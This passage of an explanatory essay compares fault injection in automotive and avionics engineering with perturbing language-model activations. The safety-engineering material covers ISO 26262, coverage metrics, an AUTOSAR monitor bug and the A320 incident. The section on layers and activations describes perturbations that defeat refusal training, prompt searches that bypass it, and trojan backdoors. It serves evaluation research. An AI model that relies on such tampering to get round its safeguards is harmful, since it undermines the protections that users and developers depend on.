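# Fault injection in safety-critical engineering as a precedent for attacks on neural network activations

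## Faults in machines and perturbations in neural networks

Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of faults or errors into a system to observe how it responds. Engineers have long used it to test cars, aircraft and secure chips. A typical test pauses a program, changes a number in memory or in a register (a small store inside the processor), then resumes the program and records what the machine does. AI safety researchers have recently begun to test language models, the systems behind chatbots, in a similar way. They alter the numbers a model computes internally while processing text to see whether it does things it otherwise would not. Some, including Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, justify the practice by appealing to safety engineering.

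### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as a defect or disturbance, an error as the wrong internal state it causes, and a failure as wrong behaviour visible from outside the system.

Suppose a car's software stores the speed as a 16-bit whole number, in hundredths of a kilometre per hour. At 50 km/h the memory holds 5,000, or 0001001110001000 in binary. An energetic particle passes through the chip and flips one of these digits. The particle strike is the fault, and the wrong number in memory is the error. If the cruise control then reads a speed that is far too low and opens the throttle, the unwanted acceleration is the failure.

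Between the error and the failure there is usually a safety mechanism, a part of the system whose job is to detect or contain errors. Here it could be a plausibility check, a few lines of code that test whether a value can be right. One check might reject any speed outside 0 to 250 km/h. Another might compare each reading with the one before it, a hundredth of a second earlier, and reject a change of more than 1 km/h. What they catch depends on which digit flipped:

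| Value of the flipped digit | Speed now in memory | Range check | Rate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 377.68 km/h | catches it | catches it |
| 4,096 | 9.04 km/h | misses it | catches it |
| 8 | 49.92 km/h | misses it | misses it |

Neither check detects the last error, but it does no harm. The middle error is dangerous in a car that has only the range check, because 9 km/h is a plausible speed for a car.

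Many errors never cause a failure. The program may not use the corrupted value again, or may overwrite it before using it, as the next wheel-sensor reading would do here. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant when it has not yet produced an error. For example, a programming mistake in a branch of code that runs only when two sensors disagree stays dormant until they do.

Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms*, tested how bit flips affect a controller that holds an engine at a set speed by moving its throttle between 0 and 70 degrees. They ran the control program on a real processor, with a simulated engine, and flipped 9,290 bits, one per run. About 74% of the flips had no effect on the output. The processor's built-in mechanisms detected another 21%. The remaining 5% sent a wrong throttle angle to the engine with no alarm. Most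 of these deviations were trivial, but 50 flips (0.54% of the total) had severe effects. Eleven of the 50 drove the throttle to one end of its range and left it there for the rest of the ten-second run.

Most of the severe cases came from errors in a single variable, a running total that the controller carries from one cycle to the next, so new readings don't overwrite an error in it. Vinter and colleagues added range checks on this total and on the output, and made the controller reuse the previous value if a check failed. In 2,372 further runs, the severe cases dropped to four, and none locked the throttle. One error that the new checks could not detect changed the total from about 10 degrees to 69. No engine would need such a jump, but 69 is within the permitted range, which was all the check tested.

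### Why engineers do not wait for the fault

Ordinary testing feeds a system inputs and inspects the outputs. It cannot cover every possible input. More seriously, it cannot trigger faults of this kind, because no position of the accelerator pedal flips a bit in memory. Engineers can instead watch machines in service until something goes wrong, but Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer point out in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (1997) that errors in service are infrequent, field conditions vary so widely that the statistics are doubtful, and a crash often comes long after the error that caused it and is hard to recreate.

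In a healthy car the plausibility check passes every time, so the code that handles a failed check never runs, and a year of faultless driving is no evidence that it works. *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques* (Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues, 2003) treats faults as the inputs that fault-tolerance mechanisms exist to handle. On this view, injecting a fault tests these mechanisms in the same way that supplying ordinary inputs tests other components.

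Engineers also use fault injection to measure a mechanism's coverage, which is the share of faults it handles. A small shortfall in coverage can account for most of the risk. If a bit flipped in the throttle controller once every 100,000 hours of driving (an invented rate) and 5% of flips gave an undetected wrong output, there would be one such output every two million hours. The experiment measures only the 5%, so the fault rate has to come from another source. Hsueh and colleagues state that fault injection alone cannot give the mean time between failures or availability.

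The first experiments, in the 1970s, involved shorting connections on circuit boards. Laboratories later built dedicated equipment, such as Messaline, developed in Toulouse, which could force false signals onto 32 points of a circuit at once and was used on systems including a computerised railway interlocking. A Swedish rig called FIST exposed a processor to heavy ions in a vacuum chamber. During the 1990s much of the work moved to software. Ferrari, from the University of Texas at Austin, interrupted a running program and changed its registers or memory to imitate a hardware fault, while Xception, from Coimbra in Portugal, used debugging features already present in the processor. In tests with Xception, up to 73% of the faults injected into some units of one processor produced wrong results that nothing detected. Software tools are cheap, and they let the experimenter choose the exact location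 of a fault and repeat the run. Both are difficult with an ion beam, but the beam causes real faults and reaches parts of a chip that software cannot address.

Engineers have since extended the method from hardware faults to software faults. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes deliberately injecting software faults as a way to anticipate the worst that faulty software could do. When Christmansson, Hiller and Rimén (1998), in *An Experimental Comparison of Fault and Error Injection*, put 1,600 software faults and 5,400 errors into an embedded real-time system, preparing the faults took about 120 times as long as preparing the errors. Engineers therefore often skip the fault and write the wrong value straight into memory, which they still call fault injection. How closely such errors resemble those that occur in service is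 a separate question, which they call representativeness.

### Where, what and when

Every such experiment needs a fault model, which specifies what fault to inject, where and when. Vinter and colleagues chose a location at random from 2,250 storage elements in the processor and inverted a single bit there just before a randomly chosen instruction. Another team might hold a wire permanently at zero, or inject the fault when the program reads a particular address.

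These choices can decide the result. Hiller (2000), in *Executable Assertions for Detecting Data Errors in Embedded Control Systems*, tested plausibility checks in a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable strung between two braked drums. The checks tested properties such as range and rate of change, and guarded seven critical 16-bit variables. Hiller flipped each of the 112 bits in turn, with 25 simulated landings per bit. The checks detected 74% of these errors, and 99.6% of the ones that led to a failure. The errors they missed were mostly in the low-order bits, as in the last row of the table above. Hiller then flipped bits at random addresses in the program's working memory and in its stack, which holds the temporary data of its subroutines. The same checks detected 39% of these errors that led to a failure. The machine and the checks were the same in both experiments, so a coverage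 figure is of very little use without its fault model.

The fault model also depends on which kind of fault the engineer is concerned about. A particle strike is a random fault, and engineers can estimate its rate from physics and measurement. If a programmer's mistake causes the tyre pressure to overwrite the speed, the fault is systematic. Every car of that type leaves the factory with it, and the wrong speed appears whenever conditions trigger the faulty code. Someone may also corrupt the speed deliberately. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault, and give the example of heating a memory chip with a hairdryer until it makes errors that break the software's security.

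A particle strike, a design fault and an attacker can all leave the same number in memory, but assessing the risk from each requires different evidence. The average effect of a bit flip across sixteen positions is useful for studying particles, which are equally likely to hit any of them. It is less useful for studying an attacker, who will choose a bit that changes the number a lot, such as the one worth 4,096. Avižienis and colleagues noted that specialists considered probabilistic evaluation infeasible, or its results of no significance, for safety against accidental design faults and security against deliberate faults, because neither had an accepted probability theory.

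### Layers and activations

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the tokens so far, does some arithmetic on it and passes revised lists to the next layer. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token with a high score, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Che and colleagues used the chat version of Llama 3 8B, an openly released model from Meta, in their experiments. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token.

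Those intermediate numbers are the activations. They differ from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text. In the car example, the weights correspond to the program and the activations to the variables in memory.

Now cut the stack at some layer. Call everything below the cut *f* and everything above it *g*. For an input text *x*, the activations at the cut are *f(x)* and the model's output is *g(f(x))*. An activation perturbation adds a list of numbers δ at the cut, so that the output becomes

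*g(f(x) + δ)*.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses this notation and presents it alongside the more familiar attack on the input, *g(f(x + δ))*. The two attacks look similar for images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Text tokens are discrete, with no small steps between them, but the activations they produce are continuous, so gradients can give the direction in which to perturb those activations.

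The flipped speed bit fits the same formula. Let *x* be the signals from the wheel sensors, *f* the code that turns them into a speed and *g* the cruise control. Then *f(x)* is 5,000, and the dangerous flip in the table is δ = −4,096.

The motives for perturbing neural networks are similar to those for injecting faults into machines. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, then search for prompts that bypass this training. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on the worst possible. A trojan, a hidden behaviour planted during training and activated by a particular trigger, closely resembles a dormant fault, and testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to type it. Casper and colleagues hypothesise that such failures may be easier to provoke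 from inside the network, where concepts are represented in a more compressed and abstract form than in raw text. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the same reason for working on intermediate layers, which is that it requires no example of the input that would trigger the problem. Shared tools are beginning to appear for tampering attacks, which change a model's activations or weights instead of its input. *TamperBench* (2026) combines attacks, defences and standard measures in one toolkit.

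### Does the resemblance carry any weight?

A particle can turn 5,000 into 904, but whether anyone can add a given δ to a model's activations depends on their access to the model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can add any δ. A customer typing into a company's chatbot can change the activations only through text, and no text would produce some values of *f(x) + δ*. Casper and colleagues perturb activations to prepare a model for inputs that nobody has foreseen, so their δ stands in for the effects of those inputs. They say explicitly that they are not concerned with an attacker who has access to the activations.

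Researchers often compute the δ that does the most damage within some limit, and they usually don't draw it at random. This makes the perturbation more like a fault induced with a hairdryer than one caused by a cosmic ray, so the resulting success rate isn't comparable to Vinter's 5%. Engineers also know what the speed variable stands for and which values it may take, whereas no specification lists the permitted values of 4,096 activations at layer 12.

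Perhaps the most awkward difference is that fault injection tests a safeguard against the problem it was designed for, while an activation attack may not. A plausibility check exists to deal with corrupted values, so a corrupted value is a fair test of it. Developers train a model to refuse so that it will handle harmful requests. If the model refuses a request in every wording testers try, but complies once someone adds a perturbation δ to its activations at layer 12, the test has defeated the training with something it was never meant to handle.

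Engineers accept fault injection results as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If one flipped bit opens a throttle, they have to address that hazard even if it has never occurred in a car on the road. Is it equally serious when adding one perturbation δ to a model's activations makes it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse? And if the model still refuses, is that as good evidence of safety as a controller surviving its bit flips?

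## Fault injection in car electronics under ISO 26262

In the car industry, engineers usually inject faults to help show compliance with ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety. Functional safety concerns hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. Four of the second edition's twelve parts matter most here: Part 4 on the whole system, Part 5 on hardware, Part 6 on software and Part 11 on semiconductors.

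Carmakers are not legally required to follow ISO 26262. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, explains that the standard is not an EU regulation and that a car can get type approval without it. But German carmakers are liable for damage unless they can prove they used state-of-the-art methods, and the industry typically treats full compliance with the standard as the minimum. Most contracts with electronics suppliers also require compliance.

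A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. ISO lists the 2018 text of Part 5 as published and due for revision. ISO's project page for Part 7, on production and operation, shows a third-edition working draft whose comment period has closed. The Serbian standards institute's copy of ISO's project data shows Part 1 at the same stage, with comments closing on 3 March 2026. A working draft still has to go through rounds of committee comment and national voting, so the 2018 edition remains current in late 2026.

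### From a hazard to a safe state

Developers begin by listing what could go wrong on the road. They rate each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, the likelihood of the driving situation and the ability of the driver or others to keep control. They use these ratings to assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). Part 1 of the standard, the vocabulary, defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent (ISO, 2018). A cruise control fault that opens the throttle on a motorway would rate far higher than a failed reading light. Software with no safety role needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

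The level then passes from the hazard to a safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate unless asked to", and then to the hardware and software that must achieve that goal. A part that serves several goals takes the highest of their levels.

Many of the safety mechanisms that protect these goals are simple. ZVEI describes storing a second copy of an important variable with every bit inverted. For the speed of 50 km/h in the earlier example, the program would store 0001001110001000 and 1110110001110111, and compare the two whenever it reads the speed. This would catch all three flips in that example, including the small one that both plausibility checks missed. It would not catch a wrong speed from the wheel sensor, because the program would store the wrong value and its inverse. ZVEI also recommends placing known patterns at the edges of a memory area, where an overflow would overwrite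 them. For ASIL C and D, developers typically need a hardware unit that blocks one program from writing to another's memory.

After detecting an error, the system has to respond, for example by entering a safe state, a condition without unreasonable risk. For cruise control, the safe state might be off, leaving the driver to control speed with the pedal. Switching off power steering in a bend is less clearly safe, and the standard's vocabulary includes emergency operation, a temporary mode that lasts until the system reaches a safe state.

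Under Part 5, developers cannot count a safety mechanism toward the hardware metrics if it controls a fault too late to prevent the hazard. An injection test therefore has to record whether the system reacted and when.

In one of ISO's examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and enters its safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors drift together, the difference can stay below 5 °C, and the system doesn't detect the fault. An engineer who tests the system by corrupting one sensor at a time would see the check work and miss this weakness.

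### What developers do under each part

Reyes (2012), in *Virtualized Fault Injection Methods in the Context of the ISO 26262 Standard*, summarised the role of fault injection as the standard's first edition came out. Under Part 4, fault injection at system level tests safety measures that normal driving does not trigger. For example, an engineer might stop a counter that a supervising program checks periodically, then confirm that the control unit resets and stops sending messages. Under Part 5, engineers inject faults into hardware to see how its safety mechanisms respond. Under Part 6, they corrupt software or hardware components to test the software's safety mechanisms.

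The standard grades each method at each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation for or against) (ISO, 2018). Reyes reported that the first edition grades fault injection "++" for ASIL C and D at system level. *Functional safety verification for ISO 26262*, a conference presentation, gives the grades for chips but doesn't name an edition. Two makers of software testing tools reproduce grades from Part 6. Parasoft lists the grades for software integration, where separately written units run together, and cites the 2018 edition. Rapita Systems lists the grades for testing a single unit but doesn't name an edition.

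| Level of test | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D | Edition cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | + | + | ++ | ++ | None |
| Software integration | + | + | ++ | ++ | 2018 |
| Software unit | + | + | + | ++ | None |

Two writers can therefore make different claims about ASIL C and both be right, if one is referring to the integration table and the other to the unit table.

For unit tests, fault injection under Part 6 means inserting arbitrary faults, for example by changing the code or corrupting the values of variables or CPU registers. Changing the code introduces a fault, while corrupting a value puts an error directly into the machine's state. Because the faults can be arbitrary, a tester can set a variable to a wrong value without first showing how that value could arise. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) judged the method applicable to machine-learning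 components too, although how to inject faults depends on the type of model.

ISO added Part 11 in the second edition as guidance on applying the standard to semiconductors. Sini, Violante and Tronci (2022), in *A Novel ISO 26262-Compliant Test Bench to Assess the Diagnostic Coverage*, used Part 11's list of ways a chip's blocks can fail. A block may omit its function, perform it when it should not, perform it at the wrong time or deliver a wrong value. For a processor, an omission means not executing some sequence of instructions. Sini and colleagues turned these descriptions into faults in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Their test bench can fix one of the register's bits at 0 or 1, or freeze the whole register, from a chosen moment until the end of the run. A program counter with a fixed bit cannot reach some addresses, so the processor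 skips the instructions stored there.

Developers can omit even a highly recommended method if they justify doing so. In tables whose entries have plain numbers, they apply every method recommended at their ASIL, or replace one and explain why the substitute still meets the requirement. In tables whose entries have letters, such as 1a, 1b and 1c, they choose a suitable combination, preferably of the more strongly recommended methods, and justify their choice. Even a single method can be enough with a good rationale. For example, a team with a short checksum routine might prove mathematically that the routine rejects every single-bit error and argue that injecting such errors would add nothing, but it would have to convince the safety assessor.

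Secondary sources often miss this distinction. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), for instance, states that ISO 26262 "requires extensive fault injection testing", but developers must meet the underlying requirement and justify their methods. In practice the difference may be small at ASIL D, where developers can expect questions if they leave out a highly recommended method, but it matters to anyone who cites the standard as a precedent.

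### Diagnostic coverage and the single-point fault metric

For hardware, developers also have to quantify how well their safety mechanisms work. ISO defines diagnostic coverage as the percentage of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. Common faults therefore count for more than rare ones. The definition normally excludes safe faults, which do not noticeably raise the risk of violating a safety goal.

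Suppose a chip suffers 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours of operation. With 99% coverage, its safety mechanisms handle 990 of these and leave 10 uncovered. With 97% coverage they leave 30, and with 90% they leave 100. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would then have 3, 9 or 30 uncovered failures a year.

The single-point fault metric covers all the hardware relevant to a safety goal. It measures how much of the total failure rate remains after subtracting the faults that can violate the goal on their own:

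*single-point fault metric = 1 − (λ_SPF + λ_RF) / λ_total*

Here λ_SPF is the rate of single-point faults, which occur in parts with no safety mechanism. λ_RF is the rate of residual faults, which are faults that a part's safety mechanism does not cover. The total, λ_total, includes safe faults. If 400 of the chip's 1,000 failures are harmless and its mechanisms cover 95% of the other 600, then 30 remain uncovered. The chip's diagnostic coverage is 95%, but its single-point fault metric is 97%.

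*Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC* (Likhopoy, Park and colleagues) lists the targets for this metric as at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D, with none for ASIL A. ISO puts the B in parentheses in the clauses on these targets, which makes the ASIL B target a recommendation.

A component with high coverage can still have too many uncovered failures. If a chip had 100,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, 99% coverage would still leave 1,000 of them uncovered. Under Part 5, developers therefore also assess whether the remaining risk is low enough, either by estimating an overall failure probability or by examining each cause separately.

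All these figures describe random hardware failures. ISO points out that Part 5 contains such quantitative evaluations, unlike the software phases of development. Developers have no target for the percentage of software faults their mechanisms must catch.

### How Samsung reached 91.49%

Likhopoy and colleagues, engineers at Samsung and Siemens, describe how they measured coverage for a car's video-sensing neural processing unit, a block of circuitry that runs neural networks. They aimed for the 90% coverage target for ASIL B, plus 1.21 percentage points to allow for sampling error.

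Their main safety mechanism was a self-test in which the chip runs a known calculation and compares a checksum of the result with a stored reference. To test it, the engineers emulated the design and recorded a run without faults, known as a golden run. They then repeated the run with one wire at a time stuck at 0 or 1, and checked whether the output changed and whether an alarm went off. They did not inject temporary faults such as bit flips.

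At first, the self-test detected only 36.7% of the faults in one of the main processing blocks. The engineers found that extreme input values, such as all zeros or all ones, saturated the arithmetic and masked the fault, while mid-range values let a one-bit difference reach the output. After five rounds of adjusting the inputs, detection in that block reached about 90%. This improved the self-test itself, since the same inputs should also work for finding faults in the car.

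The self-test's final result was 91.49%, just above the target. That result depends on how one counts harmless faults. Of the 4,694 faults listed for that block, the self-test detected 3,827 and left 167 uncovered. The other 700 counted towards coverage because the tools or the engineers had concluded they could not affect the output. Engineers made that judgement for 227 of them, including faults in debugging and power-saving features.

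Likhopoy and colleagues count harmless faults as covered and call the resulting figure diagnostic coverage. This way of counting fits the single-point fault metric, to which the 90% target applies, but not ISO's definition of diagnostic coverage. Excluding harmless faults lowers the figure across all the blocks from above 90% to about 89%, based on their published counts. The lower figure is a cautious estimate because it treats some faults as dangerous even though they had no visible effect.

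### How many injections are enough

A modern chip has too many possible faults to inject them all, and *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* describes full campaigns as prohibitively resource-intensive for complex automotive chips. Engineers therefore inject a sample of the faults, and they need to know how large it should be.

Suppose that the true coverage is *c* and that an engineer injects *n* faults, each chosen independently and at random. The probability that the mechanisms catch all of them is *cⁿ*. If coverage were exactly 99%, the probability of catching 299 out of 299 would be

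*0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05*.

If a component's coverage were below 99%, the probability of 299 injections without an escape would be less than 5%. Such a run therefore supports the claim that coverage is at least 99%, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes how reliably the procedure rejects components with lower coverage, not the probability that this component reaches 99%.

The same calculation gives 99 injections for a target of 97% and 29 for 90%. If one fault is missed, the total needed to support 99% coverage rises to 473 injections.

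Other teams choose a margin of error in advance. *CHAOS* (2026), which presents a tool for injecting faults into simulated processors, uses three settings: a 5% margin at 95% confidence, 5% at 99%, and 1% at 99%. Under the usual formula for a large population, with the most cautious assumption about the result, these require roughly 385, 660 and 16,600 injections. A 5% margin is too coarse for ISO 26262, whose targets for ASIL C and D are only two percentage points apart.

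All this holds only if the sample is representative of the faults that occur in service. If a chip's mechanisms catch every fault in its memory but none in its logic circuits, where 20% of real faults occur, the true coverage is 80%. An engineer who injects faults only into memory would still see the mechanisms catch all 299, or all 10,000, of them. Sini and colleagues warn that results from their test bench cannot be used directly in the metrics of Part 5. The probabilities of the underlying faults have to come from the chip maker's safety manual or from the literature.

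Harmless faults can increase the number of injections needed here too. In the throttle experiments by Vinter and colleagues, about 74% of bit flips had no effect on the output. At that rate, an engineer who counts only flips that affect the output would need around 1,150 injections to obtain 299.

The calculation is also of little use for assessing deliberate attacks, since 99% coverage of a million equally likely faults still leaves 10,000 uncovered for an attacker to look for.

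### A defect in a commercial timing monitor

*On the Effective Use of Fault Injection for the Assessment of AUTOSAR* describes tests of safety mechanisms in a commercial operating system for cars, supplied by an outside company. The study shows that fault injection can produce findings other than a percentage. Piper, Winter and Suri of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Fuhrman of General Motors carried it out using the 2011 edition of ISO 26262.

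AUTOSAR is the standard software architecture for cars. It lets carmakers combine programs from different suppliers on one control unit, so a program with a low ASIL may share a processor with one that controls the brakes. Under ISO 26262, the low-ASIL program must not interfere with the braking program. AUTOSAR therefore includes mechanisms that keep programs out of each other's memory, check that they run their steps in the right order, protect the messages between them and monitor their timing.

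Piper and colleagues chose timing because its monitors were among the newest mechanisms and were almost entirely software. Earlier studies had mostly used bit flips and corrupted data, which represent timing faults poorly. One monitor limits how long a task (a scheduled piece of a program) may run, and another limits how long it may hold a resource that other tasks need. Two more track how often tasks start and how long they block interrupts.

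They used three fault models:

| What | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that uses up processor time, for a set period or forever | Inside a monitored task | After the task has started a chosen number of times |
| The same loop | Between taking a shared resource and releasing it | The first time the task takes the resource |
| An arbitrary limit on how long the task may hold the resource | The operating system's record of the task's time limits | Before the monitor reads the limit |

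They ran a simple adaptive cruise control program on a development board with a dual-core processor. The program had six tasks, which ran every 10 or 40 milliseconds in a fixed order of priority. A computer controlled the tests through the board's debugging connection. The team built all the injection points into the program and switched them on as needed, so they didn't have to reload the software for each test.

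The first set of tests compared a 45-second golden run with runs in which a task hung. In the case described in detail, the task handling the accelerator pedal entered an endless loop after 20 seconds. With the monitor's response disabled, the car lost its accelerator, and the braking and steering signals also went wrong because manual braking and steering ran in a lower-priority task that no longer got processor time.

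With the monitor active, the operating system stopped the hung task in every cycle. The accelerator signal was still wrong, because the fault was permanent and stopping the task did not repair it. But braking and steering now matched the golden run exactly, so the monitor had kept the error in one task from spreading to others, as intended.

For the second set of tests, Piper and colleagues searched the operating system's source code for assumptions that its developers might have made, and found eleven possible targets. One was a timer that two of the monitors shared. When a task takes a monitored resource, the operating system compares the running time the task has left with the time it may hold the resource, and sets the timer to the shorter one.

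Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task has 5 milliseconds of running time left and may hold the resource for 8 milliseconds. The timer should go off after 5 milliseconds, and the operating system should report that the task has run too long. If the task may hold the resource for only 3 milliseconds, the operating system should instead report that the task has held the resource too long.

The team made the task hang while it held the resource, and varied the holding limit between runs. Half of the limits were shorter than the task's allowed running time and half were longer, so they expected the monitor to report half of the errors as a resource held too long and half as a task running too long. The monitor detected every error at the right moment, but reported them all as a resource held too long.

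The monitor detected 100% of the errors, so a coverage figure would not have revealed this defect. A wrong label can still trigger the wrong response, because the operating system passes the type of error to a routine that stops the task, shuts down the control unit or ignores the problem depending on that type.

The official configuration tool would have refused some of the limits that Piper and colleagues injected. Writing these values into memory was a quick way to explore the monitor's behaviour, but the vendor could have dismissed a failure that occurred only with them. The team therefore traced the cause and found that the mislabelling also occurred with permitted settings, whenever a task ran out of running time while holding a resource. This made the defect a problem for actual cars. The vendor reproduced it, accepted it as a bug and fixed it in later releases.

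The team needed only about 200 experiments, while large campaigns can run to hundreds of thousands. Choosing the target by reading the code probably helped more than extra experiments would have, but one case is not enough to establish how often this works.

Piper and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 recommends fault injection but gives very little guidance on how to design, build or run the experiments. Reyes had made much the same point in 2012. For timing monitors, the standard and the AUTOSAR documents listed only a few effects, such as deadlocks and blocked execution. This list at best suggests what to inject, so Piper and colleagues had to work out for themselves where and when to inject it. They also note that the AUTOSAR documents had no fault models for several simultaneous faults, although ISO 26262 explicitly considers failures that result from a combination of faults.

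## Corrupted memory in the Airbus A320 and in Toyota's throttle control

Piper and colleagues could tie their injected fault to settings that real cars use. After an accident, engineers instead have to work out whether corrupted memory caused the machine to misbehave. In 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched down in cruise, and Airbus attributed the danger to radiation. In 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard that a single flipped bit could make a Toyota Camry accelerate out of control. Nobody has published a corrupted value recovered from the aircraft or the car.

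### JetBlue flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from BEA, the French accident investigators. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation. Its record of the case appears in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB*.

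Pilots move an A320's control surfaces through computers. Two of these, the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), control pitch and roll. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that JetBlue told the US regulator the flight data pointed to ELAC 2, and that the airline replaced the unit. BEA adds that the pitch-down probably happened during an ELAC switchover.

On 28 November Airbus sent operators an alert about one version of the ELAC running software L104. Airbus warned that exposure to solar flares could, in the worst case, move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify each affected ELAC before the next flight, but could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop.

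For most aircraft, the fix was to return to the previous software version, L103+. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware. Airbus (2025) estimated that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 of them still needed the fix.

The NTSB has been more cautious about the cause. In its record, it describes the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor" and attributes this finding to a preliminary assessment by Airbus. Investigators examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, in France, and also removed other components and sent them to their makers for testing. The NTSB published a preliminary report on 29 January 2026 and lists the investigation as ongoing.

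### Ruling out the other explanations

A single-event upset is hard to confirm afterwards. A particle flips a bit without damaging the chip, and the next value written to that location removes the error, so a technician can then test the computer and find nothing wrong.

*Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, Belgium's solar research centre, describes how Airbus tested several possible explanations on a development simulator connected to real aircraft parts, including computers and hydraulic equipment. Airbus ruled out all of them except an upset caused by radiation. Such a test is more convincing than a purely mathematical model because real computers have the timing and quirks of the equipment on board.

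Still, elimination can miss the true cause. If the cause was a software error that occurs only with rare timing during a switchover, and no simulated run reproduced that timing, Airbus would have ruled the error out or never considered it. SIDC doesn't report that anyone reproduced the pitch-down by flipping a bit, and doing so would have shown only that an upset could cause such an event.

The proposed source of the particle has drawn more public criticism. Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) reports that scientists at the University of Surrey found this "somewhat puzzling" because the aircraft had met only normal radiation for its altitude that day. SIDC also notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress.

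Both articles offer galactic cosmic rays as an alternative. These arrive constantly from outside the solar system, so they can cause an upset without a solar storm. A flipped bit therefore remains a possible explanation, but one that is harder to test, because a cosmic ray could have struck on any flight on any day.

A real solar storm followed on 11 November, while aircraft were still flying with L104. Radiation at airliner altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level, according to SIDC, and scientists estimated that aircraft memory could have suffered around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak. The European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts flight* quotes the agency's space weather coordinator as saying that nobody had reported major effects on aviation. This is only weak evidence against Airbus's account, because five hours at ten times the normal rate would produce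 as many upsets as about two days of ordinary flying, and two days without a pitch-down would not be surprising.

### Why a software update could matter

Software cannot stop a particle from hitting a chip. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, struggled to see how new software could make a computer more susceptible to the effects of a hit, unless the software's developers had removed protective code. He made this point in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (Ladkin, 2025), a message he sent to a mailing list of safety engineers two days after the recall began.

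Another possibility, which Daniels (2026) presents as a guess in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, is that L104 added a function whose results the other channels did not cross-check and whose critical data had no backup copies. Airbus has published nothing that would confirm this.

Such backup copies are an ordinary precaution. Daniels helped write the landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted. Two copies let a program detect a mismatch, as in the earlier automotive example, but a third also lets it identify and repair the wrong copy. Memory with error-correcting codes does something similar in hardware, although it does not protect the processor's registers.

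The incident happened soon after the release of L104, and Daniels also infers from this that upsets are fairly common and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. The inference assumes that an upset caused the incident. Without that assumption, the short interval could instead suggest an ordinary software defect.

### False sensor data on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, flown by Qantas as flight 72, pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, according to Ferreira and Federico (2022) in *Comparative Analysis of the Aeronautical Certification Process Against Nonionizing Radiation*. One of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply speed, altitude and similar measurements, had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. Some of these were values for the angle of attack, the angle at which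 the wing meets the air.

The flight-control computers had a filter for spikes in the angle-of-attack readings. After a spike, they ignored the new reading and used an earlier good value for 1.2 seconds. If a second spike was present when that period ended, the filter let it through. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart therefore made the computers push the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) concluded that a design limitation in the software and the failure of the air data unit together caused the accident. Airbus then redesigned how the computers process the angle of attack.

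Writers still disagree about what set off the fault in the air data unit. Ferreira and Federico list an upset as a possible cause, whereas SIDC reports that the investigators considered one extremely unlikely. Astronomy describes the exact cause as unknown. The pitch-down can be explained without knowing the cause, because the flight recorder contained the spikes and engineers could work out from the software what a pair of spikes at that interval would do. The public record for JetBlue 1230 contains no corrupted value from which to begin such an analysis.

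### What certification asks about upsets

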